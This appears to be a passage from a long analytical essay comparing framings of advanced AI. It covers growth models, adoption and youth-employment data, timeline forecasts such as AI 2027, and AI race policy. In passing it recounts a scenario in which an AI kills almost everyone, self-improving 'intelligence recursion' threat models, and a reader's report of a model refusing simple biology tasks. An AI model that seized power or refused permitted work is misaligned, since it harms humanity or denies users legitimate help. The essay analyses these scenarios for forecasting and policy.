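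The law assumes that people keep doing the job the same way, but sometimes they change the process to remove a slow step. Email let people send messages without postmen, and a builder might switch to precast concrete parts. Permits are harder to avoid, because they are slow partly to give neighbors time to object.

### Weak links

Economists apply a similar idea to the whole economy. In 2019 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modeled AI as machines that gradually take over tasks. In their model, bottlenecks could hold growth down, but growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

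Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the bottlenecks "weak links". A restaurant with unlimited free cooking can still serve only as many people as its tables and waiters can handle. Jones gives another example in the essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had available in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive, because people still have to decide what to compute.

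Jones and Tonetti ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks now account for a share *s* of GDP, then:

*new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))*

This time, *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When *σ* is 1, infinite productivity at a single task would make total output infinite. The table shows the gain for software, which is about 2% of GDP, and for half of all paid labor, which is about a third of GDP. The second case is a proxy for work done at a computer.

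| *σ* | Gain from infinitely productive software | Gain from infinite productivity at half of all labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a *σ* of 0.3, at which infinite productivity in a third of the economy raises GDP by only about 18%. The effect on annual growth depends on how long that rise takes. Over ten years, it would add about 1.7 percentage points a year, nearly doubling the usual American growth rate.

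The answer also depends heavily on *σ*, which nobody has measured for an economy where some tasks are almost free. Economists have measured a related quantity, how easily machines and workers replace each other. Jones and Tonetti cite estimates of 0.4 to 0.5, and a study of American manufacturing found 0.7. If *σ* were 0.7, the 18% gain would become about 160%.

The calculation also assumes that the replaced workers stay idle. If they all moved into the remaining work and were just as useful there, output of that work would rise by half, and the total gain would be nearly 80% instead of 18%. That is an upper limit, since few accountants could quickly become electricians. But over a decade many people would find other work, so 18% is probably too low even if Jones and Tonetti are right about *σ*.

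### How quickly the links could go

Jones and Tonetti also estimate how fast machines have taken over tasks in the past. A firm gains little when it first replaces a worker with a machine, because it tends to switch when the two cost about the same. The gain comes later, as the machine improves. They estimate that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. If American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their later growth in *total factor productivity*, the growth that extra workers and machines do not explain.

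To produce these figures, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated them in different years. They call this a "heroic measurement". When they assume that automation happened half as fast as ChatGPT reported, the minimum advantage of machines in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

They then use the history to project two futures. If AI continues the pattern of private business as a whole, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than under steady growth. If all machines improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060, by which point the model no longer describes anything real. This second projection also starts with growth at 4.2%, about twice the true rate.

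Even a few tasks that only people can do would eventually limit growth. Jones and Tonetti's examples are helping a confused dementia patient through the night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. If such tasks made up 5% of the total and machines became infinitely good at the rest, output would rise about 3.6-fold. After that, the economy could grow only as fast as people got better at the remaining 5%, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. In the slower future, however, growth would look the same for the next 75 years with or without such tasks, so nobody could tell whether they existed.

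Some readers think even the fast case is too slow. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) discusses a version of it in which growth reaches 13% by 2040, but predicts at least 30%, because Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also traces much of the disagreement to weak links, which economists treat as a serious constraint. Jones and Tonetti base their pace of automation on the past, so their model cannot show whether AI will depart from that pace. Someone who expects AI to learn most computer work within five years is disputing one of the model's inputs.

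The historical record supports either side, depending on the starting date. Jones points out that American growth has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years, through electricity, cars and computers. Steve Newman expects bottlenecks to slow AI only "for a while". In *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, he looks at two thousand years of world output and finds that the growth rate itself has risen. One of his readers objected that the curve looks more like several stretches of steady growth, including one since 1950. So growth can speed up a great deal, but even very important inventions may not speed it up.

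Jones does think that faster growth is "distinctly possible". The title of Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) summarizes his view of the nearer future. He also warns that weak links may speed up AI's risks while they slow its benefits, because breaking one link can be enough to do great harm. An AI that is superhuman only at software cannot run a hospital, but a criminal could use it to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

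### Ordinary work instead of genius

If weak links hold the economy back, the obvious remedy is to automate nearly all of them. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made a similar case in 2025 in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They expect growth to become perhaps ten times faster or more, which would mean about 20% a year in the United States. They think most of the gains will come from AI doing ordinary jobs, and they explicitly reject the picture of a country of geniuses doing research in a datacenter.

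American output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Official estimates credit private research and development with about 0.2 percentage points of that, and Erdil and Barnett add a similar amount for public research, so research explains only about 20% of the growth. Around half came from giving workers more equipment and buildings, and the rest from things like better management and learning on the job. Employers also spend about 20 times as much on labor in general as on research labor, so there is much more money in automating labor in general than in automating research.

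Research jobs are also harder to automate than they look. Erdil and Barnett took an official list of 14 tasks that medical scientists perform and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six. Those six included only one of the five most important tasks; the others included handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. By the time AI can do a scientist's whole job, they argue, it will be able to do most other people's jobs too.

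The growth figures probably understate research's contribution. Much of the equipment that companies bought after 1988 had to be invented first, and buying more 1988 computers instead would not have been as useful. Research has also always employed a small part of the workforce, so its past contribution does not show what 50 million extra researchers could add. Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that some economists credit research with far more growth. They reply that even on those economists' figures, 1% more research spending raises output by about 0.3%, half as much as 1% more labor.

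Erdil and Barnett's list of tasks is less of a problem for Amodei than it first seems. An AI doesn't need to handle tissue samples if it can tell a technician what to do, which is how he expects his geniuses to work. But then the technicians' work becomes the slow tenth of the project, and speeding it up takes robots, buildings and supplies. Erdil and Barnett expect AI to help science mostly by doing this kind of ordinary work that research depends on.

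So far, AI has not followed the order they predicted. It helped a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis before it had replaced ordinary workers on a large scale. But their claim was about whole jobs. By August 2026, even at Anthropic, AI was doing only about a quarter of research and development work with just high-level supervision.

If they are right, the transformation would surprise nobody, because several waves of job losses would come before the cures and the explosive growth. Public opinion about AI would also change long before AI transformed medicine. The argument does not establish when this would happen. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, a forum post by someone who had not heard the recording, reports that Barnett expected a transformation in 10 to 15 years and Erdil in 30 to 35 or more.

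### The estimates of 2024

The best-known cautious forecast came from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist, who estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity over the next decade. You can reach a number of this size by multiplying the share of the economy's work that AI takes over by the share of that work's cost it saves. If AI took over 5% of the work and saved 15% of the cost, the economy would gain 0.75% in all, or less than 0.1 points a year for ten years.

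According to Jones and Tonetti, Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices that same year and estimated 0.7 points a year. That would add up to about 7% over the decade. Their estimate is at least seven times Acemoglu's, but both are far below the 10 to 20% annual growth that Amodei thinks possible.

Both forecasts predate AI agents that can finish a day's programming without help. Anyone repeating them now would have to assume that AI can take over more of the economy's work, so Acemoglu's figure is better evidence of what a careful economist expected in 2024 than of what to expect now. In more recent work, Jones assumes that AI keeps improving very rapidly and still reaches fairly modest conclusions for the next decade, so his work is a more useful guide for a cautious reader.

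### A billion users

People have taken up AI very quickly. OpenAI said in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September that it had 1.2 billion weekly users in all, less than four years after it released ChatGPT. Tech.eu reported in October 2025 that ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million, up from 100 million in 2023. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October 2026, according to PPC Land, up from 650 million a year earlier. Adding the two companies' totals would count many people twice, and a monthly count includes anyone who opens the app even once that month.

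These figures count against anyone who expects adoption itself to take decades. They are less of a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, who separate individual use from the reorganization of whole industries. A count of weekly users doesn't measure how much work people give to AI, since it includes both someone who asks for a recipe every Sunday and a programmer who hands over half of the week's work.

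Surveys of firms give a better idea of how much changes after people start using AI. In a Banque de France survey of French firms with at least 20 employees, 67% used generative AI (Genre and Parpais, 2026). The share ranged from 64% of firms with fewer than 50 employees to more than 80% of those with 500 or more. But only 31% of the firms using it, or about a fifth of all the firms, said they had already seen productivity gains.

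The survey covered some 7,000 firms between February and April 2026, and left out shops and wholesalers. Firms mainly used AI in support functions, and 38% said the main obstacle to using it more was a lack of uses for it. This fits the slow start of electric power in factories. It could also mean that AI in early 2026 could not yet do what those firms needed, in which case better models would help without any reorganization.

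According to Genre and Parpais, the firms expect larger productivity gains over the next three years and a moderate loss of jobs, but no significant fall in their prices. If the firms are right, reorganization will take much less time than it took with electricity. But managers tend to be optimistic about their own plans, and the survey asked for their impressions of productivity rather than measurements.

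### Young workers

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford University study of records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. The study followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. It sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or do.

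Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. If it had also grown by 10% in the exposed groups, it would have gone from 100 to 110. It went to 89 instead, which is 19% lower. The 19% is therefore the gap between the two sets of occupations, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs.

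Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment rose by about 6% in the whole sample and about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of widespread job losses. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Employment held steady or grew where people more often use it to help them work.

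The researchers offer a plausible explanation. New graduates mostly know things that are already written down, and language models are very good at reproducing that knowledge. Experienced workers also know things they learned from colleagues and real cases. Toner thinks this kind of unrecorded context will keep AI uneven.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the findings, does not claim to show that AI caused the gap, and it lists several reasons for caution. The gap shrinks in comparisons between occupations that require similar education, and some of the differences began before people widely used generative AI. The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. The sample includes only firms that survived the whole period, and few of them are very small. But the gap has widened from 15% to 19% in about a year, long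 after interest rates peaked, so higher rates are an unlikely explanation.

*Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues published by the Banque de France in October 2026, found a similar pattern in France, where permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. In the French press, Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) put the fall in junior hiring at 28% in office jobs, and Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reported 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

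But fewer French workers were also leaving their jobs, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms. That comparison could hide some job losses, because fast-growing firms may be more likely to invest in AI, and their growth could offset the jobs that AI replaced.

Canadian data, by contrast, show little sign that AI has reduced employment. Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) compared occupations by their exposure to AI and by how well AI complements the workers in them. From November 2022 to December 2025, employment generally grew regardless of exposure. MoneySense summarized the agency's November 2026 study of hiring in its headline, *Little evidence AI to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Head Topics reported that hiring of young Canadians had also fallen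 in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that a weak job market was hurting young people in general.

Even Canada shows signs of a hiring problem. The Bank of Canada found that since 2019, unemployed people have had more trouble finding work in occupations highly exposed to AI than in others, while workers in those occupations have left or lost their jobs at about the same rate. The comparison begins three years before ChatGPT, so AI cannot explain all of the difference.

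Stable total employment is strong evidence against the idea that capable AI would replace workers almost at once. The growing gap among young Americans is the best evidence against the idea that any effect will take decades, though the Canadian results weaken it. Erdil and Barnett could regard the gap as the start of their first wave, though it is very small so far.

### Productivity

If AI were already doing a large part of the economy's work, output per hour should be rising quickly. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported the first official estimate of its growth in the US, an annual rate of 3.6%. In December, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) raised that figure to 4.9%, the highest since 2020.

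An annual rate shows how much productivity would grow if one quarter's pace lasted a whole year. Productivity rose by about 1.2% during those three months. A revision of more than a third within five weeks is a good reason not to rely on a single quarter. Over the year to the third quarter, productivity rose by 2.4%, up from the 2.1% in the bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

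The longer trend is a little encouraging for people who expect AI to raise growth. Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. That returns growth to about its average since 1947, 2.2%, after an unusually slow period. AI may have helped, and if it had caused the whole increase of 0.8 points, Acemoglu's estimate would have been much too low. But about three of the seven years since 2019 came before ChatGPT.

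Manufacturing productivity has grown by only 0.3% a year since 2019. This is roughly what you would expect if AI had so far helped mostly with work at a computer. But manufacturing did even worse before 2019, so AI's absence from factories is not the original cause.

Official statistics may also miss some of the benefits. Someone who asks a chatbot about a lease instead of paying a lawyer is better off, but the lawyer's fee no longer counts towards GDP. Firms that are learning to use AI spend working hours on training and new software, which can hold down measured productivity until the benefits arrive. These problems could hide a modest improvement, but hardly growth of 20% a year. The figures therefore rule out an economic transformation up to now, but they are consistent with either a slow start or a small final effect.

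Workers' share of output has meanwhile fallen to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Over the past year, hourly pay rose by 0.7% after inflation, much less than productivity. Drago and Laine fear this kind of decline from AI. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the share would keep falling towards zero if machines eventually took over every task. But the share had been declining for about two decades before ChatGPT appeared, so AI is at most one of several causes.

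## How the framings are used in forecasting

Neither picture includes a date. Forecasters who use one have to decide what counts as its arrival, including whether AI that works in a laboratory is enough or people's jobs must have changed too. Forecasts with arrival dates twenty years apart often differ on this definition as well as on how fast AI is improving.

### Amodei's dates

In October 2024, Amodei gave 2026 as the earliest date for powerful AI and said it could take much longer. In January 2026, he wrote that it "could be as little as 1–2 years away", or considerably further, and presented this as what he had said before. But that range starts in January 2027, about a year later than the earliest date he gave in 2024.

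He said more about his confidence the second time. He saw "a decent chance" that powerful AI would arrive within one to two years and "a very strong chance" that it would within the next few. He also warned that AI might not advance nearly as fast as he imagined.

Amodei tends to drop these qualifications when he speaks. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes him as saying at Davos that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". This prediction is firmer, but its milestone is easier to reach than a country of geniuses. Almost all humans know very little chemistry, so a system could beat them at it and still be far below a Nobel Prize winner. A listener who confuses the two statements will wrongly think Amodei gave a confident date for the country of geniuses.

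Amodei argues for an early date by extrapolating from past progress. As developers add computing power and training tasks, AI gets predictably better at "essentially every cognitive skill we are able to measure". Three years earlier it had struggled with primary-school arithmetic, and now some of the best engineers he knows give it almost all their coding. If the trend continues, he writes, AI must surpass people at essentially everything within a few years. The argument's weak point is its reliance on measurable skills. The skills that are easiest to measure are often the ones a computer can check, where AI improves fastest, so steady progress on them is weaker evidence about harder-to-measure work such as running a hospital.

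Powerful AI, as Amodei defines it, had not arrived by December 2026. Models were proving famous theorems and working alone for days, but they did not outdo Nobel Prize winners in most fields, and there was little sign of that level of ability in biology. This does not refute his 2024 claim, which gave only the earliest possible date, and the window he gave later runs until January 2028.

His record also looks good compared with other people's. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. If longer forecasts slipped in the same proportion, Amodei's "1–2 years" would mean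 one to six years, or 2027 to early 2032. This is only a rough guide, because the pattern for six-month forecasts may not hold for longer ones.

Amodei has warned that within one to five years AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20%, according to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar* that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's own head of economics, argued in July 2026 that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment. The five years are not over, so both men may turn out to be right. So far, the evidence supports Amodei's forecasts about AI's abilities much better than his forecasts about employment.

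### AI 2027

The AI Futures Project published AI 2027 in April 2025. The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, almost month by month and moves from one picture to the other within a year.

| Date in the scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| March 2027 | OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of an AI that programs better than any human |
| June 2027 | It has a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and most of its human researchers can no longer contribute much |
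| September 2027 | A new AI is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies think about 50 times as fast as people |
| End of 2027 | Superintelligence |

The story then has two endings. In one, OpenBrain races ahead and its AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control. Both depend on AI speeding up its own development so sharply that the country of geniuses lasts only about six months.

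The authors were less sure of the date than the title *AI 2027* suggests. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, recalls in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* that he said at the time there was only about a 20% chance of things going that fast, and that he and some others on the team had median estimates in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Wang complains that the authors kept putting important context in footnotes and repeatedly said they were not endorsing a prediction. He writes that he doesn't understand why they put 2027 in the title. Six months after publication, the authors said their timelines were getting longer.

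A story has to be set in a particular year, and the most likely year is a sensible choice even if it comes before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 a 15% chance and each of the next few years 10%. Then 2027 is the most likely single year, but the median is 2030. Wang is still right that many people will see only the title and take it for the forecast.

The team has since moved its dates both earlier and later. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for programming.

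Part of the change came from new measurements. Kokotajlo now thought that the length of task AI can complete was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. But he also reduced the length of task he thought an automated coder must complete with 80% reliability, from three years of a person's work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Three years is about 1.6 doublings more than one year, so on a simple exponential trend this reduction alone brings the date forward by about six months.

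In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear what length of task corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite length does. They preferred a new method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. They subtracted one from the speed-up, because a speed-up of one means no help, and estimated how often the remainder doubles. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the remainder is 0.5. One doubling makes them twice as fast, and another makes them three times as fast.

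The largest revision came on November 10. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the real world five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to outdo top human experts at virtually every task before 2028, a level close to that of Amodei's geniuses.

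Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an acceleration by November. They concluded that the model had been wrong. METR's estimate may also be too high, since METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. If the true figure is 1.3 and AI is responsible for the same share, AI is speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.2.

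Some of the team's other methods do not rely on METR. Extrapolating the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027, and doing the same with what its staff say about their own productivity gives mid-2028. So 2027 is much more plausible than it seemed when Wang was writing, but the team's confidence in 2027 over 2028 depends heavily on one rough estimate.

### What the surveys asked

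Surveys about AI seem to disagree even more widely. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) reported in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of responding Anthropic staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. A few months earlier, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

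The two groups of researchers asked about different things. Anthropic polled people about eight tasks, from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level discovery. According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), it asked when AI would be technically able to do each task as well as a skilled expert, whether or not anyone used it. A single discovery in one field would be enough for the Nobel-level task. Some might count the Riemann proof, although mathematics has no Nobel Prize.

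The Forecasting Research Institute asked when more than half of its panel would agree that AGI exists, assuming this happens before 2100. To qualify, a system must be on sale and beat a 90th-percentile professional in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, so the date depends on the last occupation in which AI passes. If there were 100 such occupations and AI had an independent 99% chance of having passed in each by some year, it would have only a 37% chance of having passed in all of them. Real occupations have a lot in common, which raises that probability, but the requirement is still very demanding. Someone could therefore consistently expect AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 and AGI to arrive in 2050.

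Forecasters who expect AGI to arrive late can still expect AI to change a great deal. Among experts who answered both of the rounds that the institute compared, the share who thought AI would most likely be "the technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. *Introducing LEAP*, an earlier report by the same panel's organizers, reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. That would be very close to a country of geniuses. But a commenter argued that the summary had probably misreported the answers, so the 23% is weak evidence.

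Different wording cannot explain all the disagreement, because Anthropic's staff and the public answered the same question about a Nobel-level discovery. Among staff, 91% expected one, compared with 39% of the public. The surveys handled uncertain respondents differently, but that does not close the gap. The staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option. About 12 to 21% of the public chose "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers left those answers out. Counting them as people who did not expect the discovery would lower the 39% to between 31% and 34%. When the pollsters repeated the survey with other US adults in September, 44% expected the discovery, still far below the staff figure.

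Half of the forecasters in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, apparently including physical work. That milestone is harder than the Forecasting Research Institute's, yet they expected it twenty years before the institute's experts expected theirs. Most of these forecasters had some experience in AI, but usually five years or less. The forecasting group Sentinel gave a median of 2039 for superintelligence, a system much better than the best human at every cognitive task, assuming no deliberate slowdown and no catastrophe. Such a system would easily beat a 90th-percentile professional, so this milestone is also harder than the institute's, and Sentinel expects it eleven years sooner.

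People who expect rapid progress are probably more likely to work on AI, which would make surveys of AI workers too optimistic. But AI workers also see the newest systems first. Todd's results suggest that, at least recently, outsiders have made the larger mistake, so I would treat 2047 and 2050 as rather late for the ability the institute describes.

Questions about people's own jobs are even harder to compare. Most of Anthropic's staff thought that by 2030 AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work, but only 5% of US workers thought the same about their own jobs. Both groups could be right, because AI does more for a programmer than for a cook. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected more unemployment.

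The researchers then entered each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model. The median answers implied economic growth of 17.1% in 2030 for the staff and 5.4% for the public. Few members of the public would predict 5.4% growth if asked directly, and the figure depends as much on the model as on their beliefs about AI.

### Ability and the lag before jobs change

In June 2026, Scott Alexander published separate estimates of what AI can do and how long it will take to change people's work. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of *knowledge work* jobs, roughly those done by thinking and writing.

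| Milestone | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | By 2027 | By 2034 | By 2045 |
| From AGI until AI actually does half of knowledge work jobs | Under 3 years | Under 10 years | No estimate |
| From AGI until AI is smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | Under 1 year | Under 4 years | Under 10 years |
| From AGI until AI with its own laboratories and factories could make a century of progress in a year | Under 2 years | Under 10 years | Under 50 years |

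Adding the medians is only roughly valid, but it gives dates of about 2038 for AI geniuses and about 2044 for the automation of half of knowledge work. If those dates are right, something like Amodei's country of geniuses could exist for years while most office workers kept their jobs. The last row describes something closer to the god in a box.

Alexander bases his estimate of a ten-year lag partly on the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. He expects AI to spread faster because it can do the work of an IT department and train a company's staff to use it. His main reason for thinking adoption could take longer is regulation, though he notes that regulation has delayed Waymo's self-driving cars by only about five years.

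Some readers of Astral Codex Ten merged the two estimates again. One commenter argued that if Alexander really saw a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, he should bet on employment in knowledge work collapsing by the end of that year. Another pointed out that this ignored the lag. A 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 25% chance of a lag under three years together give a one-in-sixteen chance that AI will have taken over half of knowledge work by 2030.

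That calculation assumes the two are independent, and they probably aren't. If AI started improving itself quickly, AGI would come sooner and the lag would be shorter, so the chance implied by Alexander's views should be somewhat higher than one in sixteen.

Keeping the estimates separate also shows where people disagree. Suppose two people both expect AGI in 2028, but one expects a lag of 3 years and the other, following Narayanan and Kapoor, a lag of 30. Their forecasts for jobs will differ by 27 years only because they expect different lags. Alexander's dates for ability may already be out of date, because he wrote that he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, and five months later it moved its forecasts to earlier dates.

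### Which picture can be checked?

The "country of geniuses" framing is easier to check because Amodei listed its properties. The table lists some possible signs for all four positions, including the critics'.

| Picture | A sign in its favor | A sign against it |
|---|---|---|
| God in a box | The leading laboratory's lead grows from months to years without a matching lead in chips | AI does nearly all AI research, and rivals still catch up within months |
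| Country of geniuses | AI completes projects lasting weeks in biology and business as reliably as in programming | In the early 2030s AI still needs close supervision outside mathematics and programming |
| AI as normal technology | AI able to do most office jobs has existed for ten years and does fewer than half of them | Office employment falls sharply within about three years of AI being able to do the work |
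| Many systems | Businesses keep dividing their work among models with different owners | One company's model takes most of the work |

A fall in office employment could also come from an ordinary recession. One of Alexander's readers suggested looking for unemployment and productivity rising together. Another expected AI to take over jobs during a recession, in which case the sign would be unemployment staying high as the economy recovers.

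People can disagree about whether an AI meets even a fairly precise definition. One reader thought Claude Fable already met Alexander's standard for AGI. Another replied that it refused even simple tasks involving biology files and still got stuck in loops. The AI Futures Project's milestones have a different problem, because they depend on what a company would do if it had to choose between its human staff and its AI. No company is likely to face that choice, so outsiders will have to infer the answer from things like revenue and the speed of AI progress.

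The god in a box is much harder to test. A commenter on Sentinel's forecast mentioned the AI Futures Project's definition of superintelligence. It requires an AI's lead over the best humans to be more than twice their lead over typical professionals, at virtually all cognitive tasks. In chess, the best players are rated about 2,850 and an ordinary grandmaster about 2,500, so a program would need a rating above about 3,550. The best programs are rated around that level, though mainly from games against one another. Biology and politics have no such ratings. Alexander's version, a century of technology in a year, would be obvious, but only once it was too late to prepare.

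The most useful early sign of a god in a box is a growing lead for one laboratory, because the god-in-a-box picture assumes that one laboratory leaves its rivals behind. Wang observes that Chinese laboratories have stayed close behind American ones, though the gap has varied slightly. That counts against a single dominant system for now, but people who predict a very sudden rise would expect the lead to stay small until shortly before one system became dominant.

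A missed date may also be weaker evidence against a forecast than it seems. The AI Futures Project assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and Sentinel makes a similar assumption, so if governments or companies slow AI down, neither forecast will have failed. Vague probabilities also make forecasts harder to judge. Suppose that Amodei's "decent chance" means 40%, that a skeptic says 5%, and that a reader trusts them equally. The reader would still give Amodei about a 39% chance of having been the better forecaster if powerful AI has not arrived by January 2028, and 89% if it has.

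## How the framings are used in policy

Governments have to make AI policy before anyone can show which picture is right. Some policies would help in almost any future, while others make sense only if a particular assumption is true.

| Policy | What has to be true | Picture behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Racing to build superintelligence first | The winner's lead is very large and lasts | God in a box |
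| Threatening to sabotage a rival's project | Rivals fear such a lead and can see each other's progress | God in a box |
| An international halt | Building superintelligence soon would endanger everyone, and governments can verify a halt | God in a box |
| Keeping chips from a rival | Chips limit what the rival can do during the years that matter | God in a box or country of geniuses |
| Waiting periods for new models | AI is speeding up AI research, and a few extra months would make it safer | Country of geniuses, to stop it turning into a god |
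| Helping firms and public services use AI | Use matters more than invention | AI as normal technology |
| Liability and rules for agents | Somebody identifiable is responsible for what each system does | AI as normal technology or many systems |

### A decisive lead and the chip controls

The first three policies all account for the possibility that whoever builds a superintelligence first would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Wang describes two ways this might happen. The machine could launch cyberattacks that cripple a rival's military command, or it could improve itself until its owner had a scientific lead nobody could close.

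Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how the idea of an AI race reached American officials. In 2021 a national commission chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt warned that the United States was not prepared for competition with China and called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. ChatGPT came out a month later, and three ideas then became popular in Washington: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever got there first would dominate for good. American officials settled on restricting China's access to chips as the way to slow it down.

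Transformer says that worries about AGI also partly drove the first controls. But by its timeline, the three ideas spread mostly after the controls were in place, so they better explain why officials came to treat the controls as urgent than why officials adopted them.

People who believe in a decisive lead can also easily dismiss the main drawback of the controls, which is that they push Chinese companies to develop their own chips. As Wang points out, this barely matters if the contest will be over within years. If it lasts for decades, the United States may have helped create its strongest competitor.

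The Trump administration kept the language of a race but changed what counts as winning. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said that winning means the world runs on American technology and not China's. Selling chips to China can help the US win in that sense, but someone who expects AI to give one country a decisive lead would consider the same sale close to the worst mistake a government could make.

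China may not be in the race that Americans describe. Its AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI plan, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence and is mostly about using AI across industry. The government also hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one project. Transformer takes this as evidence that the race is largely an American story. These facts are good evidence about China's intentions, but they don't refute the claim about a decisive lead, because a superintelligence could let its owner dominate a country that had never tried to build one.

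### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) accepts that a decisive lead is possible and concludes that nobody should be allowed to try for one. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is the former chairman of the commission, and Alexandr Wang ran the company Scale AI when the paper came out. The paper warns of a "strategic monopoly", in which one state's AI gives it weapons that cancel out every other state's nuclear deterrent. These might include an AI that could find every submarine in the ocean or an effective missile defense.

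The route they fear most is an "intelligence recursion." If a company ran 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, it would have the equivalent of a million researchers working on the next AI. Even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year. Their scenario starts as a small country of geniuses and may end as a god in a box.

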